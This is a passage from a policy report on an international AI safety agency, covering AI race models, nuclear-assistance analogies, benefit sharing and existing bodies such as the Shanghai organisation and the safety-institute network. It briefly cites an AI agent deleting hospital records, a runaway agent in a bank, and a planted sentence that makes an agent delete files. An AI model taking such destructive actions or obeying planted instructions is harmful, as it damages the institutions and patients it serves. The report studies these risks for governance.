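| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | The leader stops sharing |

The pact, in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race, works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Even at a gap of two, the leader does just 3 per cent better by sharing. A leader that slightly overestimated its lead would break the pact, and no government can count its lead over a rival in whole discoveries.

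The results depend on the numbers chosen. If AI brings small benefits before the breakthrough, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out, sometimes without any help. If those benefits are very large, both countries race whatever the gap. Lower stakes can also prevent the pact. If the penalty for losing were 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard in the example would accept at any gap, but the leader would never share, because it would no longer risk a serious loss in a race.

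If the leader shares technology in return for the laggard staying out of the race, the laggard remains close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal. A laggard that receives only cash falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Eventually it can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can stop paying, so a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Paying cash still looks simpler than sharing technology, and in some versions of the model it works better.

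Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can sometimes survive without full monitoring. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still be deterred by the cost and by the risk of an accident that would expose it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a delivery of knowledge every few rounds. These results are encouraging for an agency without inspectors, but they hold only for some parameter values, and Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

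In the model, a discovery the leader has already tried causes no accidents when the laggard uses it. This is a poor assumption for AI, because a chatbot that passed every test in California may still give wrong drug doses in Twi. A country that received the technology but had no one able to test it would face a risk that the model leaves out.

In the model, a leader also has little reason to bargain with countries far behind it, such as Ghana or Barbados. A leader will sometimes help such a country, though, if that country's own experiments would otherwise cause damage abroad. The argument for training small states therefore has to rest mainly on the risk of accidents and attacks that cross borders. An agreement to prevent a race would matter most between the United States and China, and it would have to offer them far more than fellowships.

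### How safety work can backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines a different choice, how much risk to take with a new military technology. Two rivals learn more about the technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both.

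In one example, one country is ahead, and losing the contest is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both countries wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, but both would use the powerful version if the laggard caught up. Below about 17 per cent, both use the powerful version from the start.

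An improvement that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely. Suppose two countries would both refuse a 21 per cent risk but accept one of 16 per cent. If each took a separate 16 per cent risk once, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 29 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both countries are using the powerful version, further safety improvements can only reduce the danger.

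Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it substantially reduces the risk of a powerful weapon, or work first on making a less powerful version safer. This advice makes sense for a technology that governments have held back because they fear accidents. It applies less to the AI agent that deleted the hospital's records, since hospitals are already using it. Letting the agent read records but not delete them would reduce harm immediately. But a hospital that installs a good monitor might then let the agent prescribe drugs, so the agency's reports should state which uses a protective measure was not built for.

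In the same model, helping a laggard catch up can either lower or raise the danger. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, the laggard is likely to gamble on it, and catching up makes it more careful. When hostility is milder or the cruder technology hardly works, the laggard waits, and catching up makes a disaster more likely. The agency could not easily tell which case applied. Lower hostility never raises the risk in the model. This supports the joint work between scientists that Ding describes, even when that work transfers little technology.

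Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities can also raise the danger in races where a small lead largely decides who wins. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If losing to a rival is 90 per cent as bad as a disaster, a leader that knows it is 0.45 ahead on the model's scale of capability accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If it knows it is only 0.09 ahead, it accepts a 90 per cent risk. These figures are too extreme to be forecasts, but they illustrate how learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader careless.

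More surprisingly, the race is at least as risky when each country knows only its own capabilities as when none knows even its own. A government has less reason to cut corners on safety if it is unsure whether doing so would help it win. This counts slightly against evaluations, which tell governments how capable their AI systems are. However, evaluations also reveal dangers that a government would otherwise miss. Countries in the race model already know how much safety they are giving up, so the model doesn't include this benefit.

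Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind and hurried its own satellite programme. The other two cases are South Africa's secret bomb programme, which did not provoke its rivals into a race, and the NPT, under which countries that knew they were far behind mostly stayed out of the race. There is only one case for each combination of openness and gap between rivals, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

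### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. Stafford and Trager count nine today, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. They credit part of this gap to a bargain like the one in their model, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civil nuclear technology.

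The history of the NPT gives them some support. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not have it, but many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Several were close enough to building a bomb to be worth persuading. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to include promises about peaceful technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

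Dane Swango disputes that this was a real trade, because the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. A study by Rebecca Davis Gibbons supports a weaker version of the bargain. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements, and she found that the prospect of civil technology persuaded some states to join.

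The most worrying evidence about assistance itself comes from Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009). In a statistical analysis, he found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. This held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

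Few countries try to build a nuclear bomb, so assistance could multiply the chance that a given country tries and still leave that chance small. To take invented numbers, if one country in 200 would start a weapons programme in a given decade without help, and help tripled that rate, 197 out of 200 recipients would still not start one. Even two extra nuclear weapons programmes would be very serious, but most trainees would have nothing to do with them.

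A signed agreement is also a crude measure of help, since one may lead to several reactors and another to only a few visits. Fuhrmann's finding about training should make an AI agency cautious, but it does not show how likely a three-month fellowship is to contribute to weapons work. Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, so a treaty against the danger may matter as much as the help does.

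*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, is closer to the agency's subject because it examines the IAEA's own technical cooperation. They found a link between weapons programmes and IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the treatment of spent fuel. Someone who can enrich or reprocess fuel knows part of what a bomb maker needs. A similar link would be much harder to explain for the IAEA's work on radiotherapy or crops. For an AI agency, the comparable risk is in the few courses on biological and cyber-attack tests.

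### Cause or selection?

Neither study could assign help to countries at random. A government that wants the option of building a bomb has an extra reason to request reactors and training, so countries that receive help may differ from the others before they receive it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries secretly want the option of a bomb, and a quarter of those 20 eventually start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. None of the other 80 does. If 80 per cent of the countries with secret ambitions seek and receive help, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, the totals are:

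| | Countries | With secret ambitions | Start a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 48 | 16 | 4 |
| Received no help | 52 | 4 | 1 |

The countries that received help are more than four times as likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, even though the help did not affect any country's decision. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing countries with similar wealth, industry and enemies, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions. Checking that the help came first doesn't remove the bias either, because a government already planning a bomb would sensibly ask for a reactor before starting its weapons programme.

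Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analyzes more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds very little support for the idea that suppliers choose recipients mainly to prevent proliferation. Fuhrmann argues that they mostly choose for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies or the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often face military threats, which also give them a reason to want a bomb. If suppliers had helped only the most peaceful governments, the statistics might have made nuclear help look safer than it is.

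The NPT's apparent benefit has the same weakness, since governments that don't want nuclear weapons can easily sign it. And if the offer of help persuades a country to join the treaty, a study that compares only countries with the same treaty status will miss that benefit. The full effect of assistance includes the skills it provides, the promises it obtains and the inspections that follow, and some of these may raise the danger while others lower it.

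Several scholars, including Matthew Kroenig, replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own research, Kroenig has found that countries that receive specifically "sensitive" nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. His finding, like Brown and Kaplow's, narrows the concern to help that is directly useful for weapons.

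The main later challenge is Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller compared countries that were building or running nuclear power reactors with countries that were not. Those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed.

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme provides useful skills and possibly plutonium, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to building weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies watch its reactors, scientists and purchases abroad, and inspectors usually visit. A country with such a programme also has more to lose from sanctions. He suggests that the early fear of proliferation may have helped to prevent it by leading governments to build these restraints.

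Miller's result does not refute Fuhrmann's, because Miller studied power programmes, and a country can train nuclear scientists for decades without building a power station. There have also been so few weapons programmes that a link may exist even if it is not statistically significant. But Miller's explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with Fred McGoldrick's observation that most nuclear-armed states relied on dedicated military programmes, secret purchases and deliberate help from existing nuclear powers. Alexander Montgomery has even argued that foreign assistance can hold a nuclear programme back.

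The nuclear studies justify tight control of a few topics, but not a general refusal to train people. An AI agency could gather better evidence on its own effects. If 200 equally qualified people applied for 90 fellowships, it could choose among them by lottery and ask all 200 two years later where they worked and what they did. This would show whether the fellowships kept people in public service or sent them to companies and armies. Two hundred people would be far too few to measure the effect on rare disasters.

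### What is different about AI

A nuclear scientist who returns home with dangerous knowledge still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count. AI has no ingredient that is both essential and scarce at every stage. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of an open-weight model, and no inspector can find all the copies. An AI safety course may therefore increase the danger more than a nuclear course would if its graduates need nothing else to misuse what they learned.

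Building a leading model, however, takes far more than knowledge. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $78 million for the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. Three months at an AI safety institute would not give a fellow's home country that computing power. For most countries, the main risk from training experts is that somebody will misuse an existing model, rather than that the country will build a dangerous one.

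The political restraints Miller describes apply only partly here. A large data centre is visible and buys its chips from a few suppliers, so foreign governments can monitor it and withhold chips. They can't do either as easily with a small team modifying an open-weight model on rented servers. Training could also provide political cover. A government might send a military hacker on a course as a health ministry official, and the hacker's later work would look much like ordinary testing. The agency could reduce this risk by asking for a candidate's employment history and calling the previous employer.

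Private ownership makes a pact harder to keep. In Stafford and Trager's model, states can share their companies' discoveries if they control access to those discoveries. In practice, a US president who promised to hand over one discovery for each new one would need the consent of several companies or a law to compel them. A company might also publish a discovery that its government had planned to offer as a reward. Chips are easier to bargain with, since the United States already restricts their export with help from Japan and the Netherlands.

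Help is even harder to separate from danger when a safety method also makes models more capable. In the nuclear bargain, the promised help was at least supposed to be separate from the forbidden weapon. In Stafford and Trager's model, both come from progress in the same technology, so each transfer moves the laggard closer to the breakthrough. That keeps the laggard's threat credible and the pact stable, but it leaves both countries closer to a dangerous race if the pact collapses.

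AI safety knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a government may value the next two years of updates more than everything it has already received. An agency that can stop sending routine updates therefore has some leverage over a member that breaks its promises.

### Access in return for restraint

Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what AI makes possible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts two reasons for it. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of AI's risk. The other is exchange, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of plants and other genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that provide them. In an AI safety treaty, countries would get money or technology in exchange for safe conduct.

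Dennis and colleagues describe what countries could offer. Their proposals fall into three groups, and skills appear in the table separately from computing power because the two behave so differently once someone has handed them over:

| Offer | Example | Can the provider stop it later? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Free cloud time for local developers | Cloud time, yes; donated chips, no | Someone may train a dangerous model |
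| Skills and training methods | Courses, research grants, details of how developers train models | Future help only | It may create more competitors |
| Access to AI systems | Cheaper subscriptions, open-weight models | Subscriptions, yes; downloaded models, no | Misuse |
| Money | A share of company profits or of taxes on them | Yes | Donors may break their promises |

A country that broke agreed safety rules could lose access to any offer the provider is able to stop. Cloud companies could also check what kind of work customers are doing on shared computers, and developers could let foreign users query a model without giving them a copy. These controls make the offers safer and more useful as rewards. Training is among the hardest offers to withdraw, which is another reason to judge it on its own merits instead of treating it as a reward for good behaviour.

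Access can greatly benefit a poor country. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. At that price, an agency could buy subscriptions for a five-person testing team for $1,200 a year. Subsidising subscriptions for an entire population would be a much larger project, for a development bank rather than 15 staff who train testers.

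Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that use pressure as well as reward. In one, an international body would certify countries that meet its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The prospect of losing this trade would influence governments more than losing a few fellowships would. But the restrictions would also involve a training agency in trade disputes, and the countries with the fewest experts would find it hardest to get certified.

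Dennis and colleagues give reasons why benefit sharing might fail even without such pressure. Governments often break promises of aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Governments may also refuse to share whatever they think gives them an advantage over rivals. Wiaterek and Snoeij note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread. A leading country could, for instance, supply AI generously until a poorer country's tax office depended on it, then threaten to withdraw it over an unrelated UN vote.

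More access might also increase the danger directly, by putting capable systems in more hands and bringing more developers into the AI race. Dennis and colleagues think that in some cases this harm could outweigh all the benefits. They recommend starting with internet connections and with AI built for specific tasks in health or farming. Safety training is not on their list, but most of it would also avoid these risks. A course on checking medical chatbots, for example, doesn't give anyone a more powerful model.

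### If AI spreads anyway

A sceptic might say that none of this matters because nobody can control how AI spreads. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model hundreds of millions of times. The cost of using leading models was also falling fast. The physicist Scott Kemp similarly argues that nuclear export controls cannot reliably stop a determined country from building gas centrifuges, because it can develop simple ones itself.

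If the sceptics are right, withholding safety training would do little to prevent misuse, since attackers could get the models and basic techniques elsewhere. Offering access to AI would then also be a weak incentive, because few governments will accept limits in return for something they can download. As control weakens, a bargain like Eisenhower's becomes less plausible, and the case for teaching people to live with a technology they will have anyway becomes stronger.

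The sceptics overstate their case if they mean all of AI. The newest models run on their developers' computers, the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and skilled testers are scarce almost everywhere. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that billions of people may be left without meaningful access to AI's benefits. A ministry in Accra can download a model in an hour and still have nobody who knows how to test it. If models spread more easily than the skill to judge them, an agency that did nothing would leave more people using systems that nobody nearby understood.

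Some gains from sharing do not depend on a bargain. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that sharing research plans, test methods and results among AI safety institutes would save them from repeating each other's work, and could lower the risk of a "race to the bottom" on safety. Sharing would almost certainly save work, but its effect on races is more speculative because the institutes do not decide how fast companies build.

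The United States gives other governments, including rivals such as China, data from its tracking of objects in orbit so that their satellites don't collide, and it asks for nothing in return. It still benefits, because debris from a collision could hit American satellites too. Sharing warnings about a faulty AI agent that runs in many countries is similar, provided the warnings include what hospitals need to switch off but not enough detail for attackers to trigger the fault.

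## Bodies that already do part of this work

Governments already share some safe-use information without an agency, and a few bodies train officials or plan to. A new organisation in Shanghai is the closest to the agency in legal form, but in November 2026 it had members and was not yet running. The network of AI safety institutes has far more testing experience, but it has no treaty and few members.

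### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members on 9 November, so at least one other state had joined by then.

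Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows only that a government intends to join. The Standing Committee of China's parliament ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The committee's decision is one sentence long and does not set out the terms. A spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation. Russia's government accepted the agreement soon afterwards and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

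The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". More detailed accounts come from RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, and from Xinhua. They give safety a smaller place than access and development:

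| | Access and development | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Three aims, from RCC | International cooperation, wider access to AI | Promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Three main functions, from RCC | Compatible products, support for open-source software | Perhaps through common technical standards |
| Three priorities, from Xinhua | Training and technical cooperation, matching suppliers with users, support for the UN's work | None named |

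The organisation's first priority is the one closest to the agency's work. Xinhua reported in July that it would include policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, with the stated purpose of making AI easier to get and letting developing countries share in the benefits. A Laotian official on a training course of this kind might learn to adapt an open-weight model to advise rice farmers, but not how to find the questions on which it gives bad advice. The same teachers could cover both in the same fortnight, so adding a safety programme would cost the organisation little.

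Members seem to have few obligations. According to Xinhua's July account, joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. That wording leaves room for necessary constraints, but none of these official accounts mentions a duty to report an incident, host a trainee or pay a fixed sum. Governments can also combine this membership with others. Georgia, for example, had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

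The organisation's location gives it a practical advantage over a training programme based in the West. American visa restrictions cover Dominica, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, five of the eight states that signed at the end of July. These states would struggle to send anyone to an American laboratory but could presumably send people to Shanghai. The location also avoids China's controls on travel by its AI specialists.

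One drawback of training by a country that sells the technology is that the trainees tend to become customers. In 1955 the United States opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, while American companies were preparing to sell reactors abroad. The graduates learned useful skills, but on American designs. The Shanghai organisation plans to match suppliers with users as well as train people, so it could easily become a way to sell Chinese models. A good early test of its independence would be whether its teachers let a class look for faults in a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba and then publish what the class found.

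### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research organisations that formed in early 2025.

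The network is based on a non-binding mission statement, so a government can leave by no longer sending people to meetings. This loose arrangement has let members start technical work quickly, and their joint tests are the best evidence so far that governments can test AI together.

In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models, mainly to see whether three teams could run the same tests and get comparable results. In the second, a larger group tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' protections were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the grades that other AI models gave to the answers. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaking private data, helping with fraud and carrying out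 cyber attacks.

A ministry in Accra can read the published results and copy much of the method. It still has to write its own test in Twi, and if that test gives strange results, nobody from the network is obliged to explain why. In its mission statement, the network promises to include countries at all levels of development, but through shared tools and information rather than regular fellowships.

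Closer sharing happens between pairs of institutes. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, in areas including biology, cyber attack and software development. They could do this because both had agreements with the companies and both governments were used to keeping each other's secrets. This fits Ding's argument about nuclear safety, which would predict that the most sensitive methods pass first between people who already trust each other.

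The agency would need the network more than the reverse, because nearly all the obvious hosts for fellows belong to the network. A small institute may worry that three visitors from foreign ministries would slow its testing. In exchange, the agency could offer help such as speakers of languages the institutes lack. Kenya's participation allowed the second exercise to include Kiswahili, and ten more countries like Kenya would let the network test in languages that its present members can hardly read.

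### The UN's panel, Dialogue and training plans

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's risks and benefits and report every year, without telling governments what to do. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, as the Bridgetown summit did.

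The panel shares safe-use information in the broadest sense, since anyone can read its reports. It has no laboratory, and its members have other jobs. If an AI agent began deleting hospital records in several countries, the panel could describe the problem in its next report, perhaps months later. A finance minister who wants to know whether the danger is real may find that report more useful than a warning about one product, but a testing team would need the product's name and version by the next morning.

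The Global Dialogue is the larger forum, open to every UN member. Governments first met in Geneva in July 2026 and are due to meet in New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot bind them or assign them work. Its main achievement so far is attendance, which matters to the many countries left out of smaller AI forums outside the UN. But attending two days of speeches doesn't teach diplomats how to run an evaluation.

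The UN system's training so far has focused more on using AI than on testing it. The General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024, and the UN's telecommunications agency offers courses through a coalition of companies and universities. Guterres wants a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The five-year plan for 300 AI safety experts would cost about 3 per cent of that. Governments have not filled the fund, though, and if they did, most of the money would probably go to processors, because a new computing centre brings a minister more publicity than a team of five testers.

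The fund would be easier to adapt than the panel or the Dialogue. Its donors could require every country that receives computing power to spend a small part of its grant on people who can test what runs on the computers. Three per cent of a $10 million grant is $300,000, which would pay a team of five for a year and a half at the assumed salary of $40,000 a year.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

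Axios reported that the United States announced an AI dialogue with China in September 2026, along with a channel for AI incidents. This is an arrangement between two governments rather than an organisation, and it does not train anyone. If the channel works, it will carry some of the most important warnings, because most of the leading developers are in these two countries.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement defined the kind of event that required a call, which suggests that a channel for "AI incidents" needs a definition too. Without one, an official would have to decide on the spot whether an event such as a runaway agent in a bank warrants alerting a rival country.

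The second need is someone who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. Governments treat contact as a favour they can withdraw to show anger, and they are most likely to be angry when a warning matters. Technical staff who handled routine AI faults through the channel every month would be harder to cut off than two ministers who had never spoken. The first official talks between the two governments on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no such routine.

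Other countries get nothing directly from the channel. If an American developer found that outsiders could take over its AI agents, the US government might tell China's within the hour, but hospitals in Ghana running the same agent would not learn of it until the developer told its customers or a journalist reported it. When they exchange a warning, the two governments could also give the agency a version without the sensitive details. They may prefer to keep the whole exchange private, though, because even revealing that a warning was sent could embarrass a company or show what an intelligence service had noticed.

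Computer security has a much wider channel, closer to what the agency would run. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, founded in 1990, links hundreds of teams from governments, companies and universities in more than 100 countries. It maintains four colour labels to mark how widely a warning may be shared, and its fellowship programme helps teams from poorer countries take part. It has no treaty, and its members are teams rather than states.

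The forum would handle some AI incidents well, such as a planted sentence that makes an AI agent delete files. It would be less suited to a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses in Twi, because nobody has broken into anything. Its membership is also affected by politics. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei after American export controls made sharing technical information with Huawei legally risky. An AI agency with both American and Chinese members would face the same problem, so it would need the exporting governments to exempt its warnings in advance.

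### The Digital Cooperation Organization

The Digital Cooperation Organization has begun talks on an AI treaty. Five states founded it in 2020, and it is based in Riyadh. Its 16 members include Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and two EU countries, Greece and Cyprus. It has so far worked more on the digital economy than on dangerous AI, though in 2025 it released a free tool that guides developers and users through the ethical and human rights risks of an AI system. Because the tool relies on their answers, it can help a ministry notice risks it had overlooked but can't detect a fault that a supplier hides.

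A treaty among these countries would lack the United States, China and nearly all the leading developers, so it could not guarantee fellows a place alongside the people who test the newest models. It might still be a good way to try out the more routine duties. The members buy much of their AI from the same foreign companies, so they could agree on one incident form and put the same clause on reporting faults into their government contracts. Suppliers would find it harder to ignore terms that Rwanda shares with Saudi Arabia than terms that Rwanda sets alone.

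Half of the members have Arabic as an official language, so they could also divide up the testing of Arabic models instead of repeating it. Saudi Arabia and Qatar could easily pay for a shared laboratory. A donor that rich would have a lot of influence over which faults the laboratory tested for, so the treaty would need to protect the testers' independence.

Pakistan belongs to this organisation and has signed in Shanghai, so it could end up with duties under two AI treaties. That is manageable if both accept the same reports. Otherwise, the official who handles AI incidents will have to fill in two separate forms at the start of an emergency.

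### Why governments want different bodies

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach, although it can't regulate anything. The administration prefers to sell American AI to other countries and make agreements with governments one at a time. The United States leads in the technology, so it gives up more than any other country when decisions move to a body with one vote per country.

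An agency that only trained people and shared information would make no decisions about American companies. It could benefit the United States, because fellows trained at the American institute would take its methods home and probably buy products that those methods can test. But in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build this kind of skill in computer security and has no control over anyone. The IAEA, which inspects Iran, was not on the list, so American officials seem to value those inspections more than training engineers from other countries.

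China presents itself as the country that answers requests from the Global South. Xi Jinping described the Shanghai organisation as an answer to such requests when he announced it, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also supports the UN's work on AI, where developing countries have most of the votes. This generosity benefits China too. Its developers give away many of the best open-weight models, and officials trained on them are likely to choose them. Common technical standards written in Shanghai would also help Chinese products. The training is still worth something to Laos or Togo, which may have no other offer.

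Beijing's weak point is openness about failures. A body that avoids constraining its members' AI industries will find it awkward to circulate a report that a member's best-known model is unsafe, especially if that member is the host. American companies and officials would resist such a report too, but the British institute or a journalist might publish it anyway.

The EU needs a new body less to protect its own citizens, because it already has an enforceable law and an AI Office that receives incident reports. It belongs to the institutes' network and, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, ratified the Council of Europe's convention on 15 May 2026. The European states among the named Shanghai signatories (Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia) are all outside the EU. The EU probably worries that a looser body would set standards that compete with its own, though it has supported open access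 in the nuclear field for decades.

The EU may be best placed to supply incident reports. Its AI Act lets the Commission and member countries exchange confidential information with regulators abroad if a bilateral or multilateral agreement protects it adequately. The agency's treaty could serve as that agreement if its secrecy rules were strict enough. European companies would still object to sending a fault report to 60 governments, so the first version might cover only faults the developer had already fixed.

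Small states have the most to gain but the fewest people to send. Barbados wants shared rules, openness about incidents and a way to switch off a foreign model, because it can't get these from a large company by bargaining alone. Nearby Dominica signed in Shanghai. The two choices are compatible, and both are reasonable for a small island that will use American and Chinese AI whatever it thinks of either government. But each new body adds paperwork, and a Caribbean ministry with one AI official can't take an active part in five organisations.

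Neighbouring countries can share the work. The smaller eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since the 1980s, and they could employ one AI testing team in the same way. The team could represent them all, and a developer would find it harder to ignore than seven separate ministries. The seven governments would have to agree on whose hospital the team should help first if two systems failed in the same week.

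Combining the existing bodies would not by itself produce the agency. The institutes have the testers, the Shanghai body has a treaty whose members want training, and the UN includes nearly every country. Only the UN has both the United States and China as members, and it doesn't oblige either of them to provide fellowships or warnings to the other members.

| Task | Closest existing work | What no body does |
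|---|---|---|
| Train AI safety experts | Courses planned in Shanghai, separate national and private fellowships | Place officials from dozens of countries in AI safety institutes every year |
| Send expert teams | Technical cooperation planned in Shanghai | Help any government that asks to test a system before it buys |
| Share test methods | The institutes' published joint tests | Keep teams outside the network supplied with new tests and advice |
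| Share restricted tests | Work between pairs of trusted institutes | Vet and equip testers across a wide range of states |
| Summarise research | The UN panel | Little is missing, though the reports come slowly |
| Share incident reports | National reporting laws, public collections of news reports | Send checked technical accounts of AI failures to all governments |
| Send urgent warnings | The American and Chinese channel, the security teams' forum | Warn every affected country about a dangerous AI fault, whether or not it is a security breach |
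| Pay for the work | The UN's proposed fund | Provide steady money for testing teams |
| Oblige states to contribute | The Council of Europe's general duty to exchange information | Make the countries with the leading developers host fellows or explain refusals |
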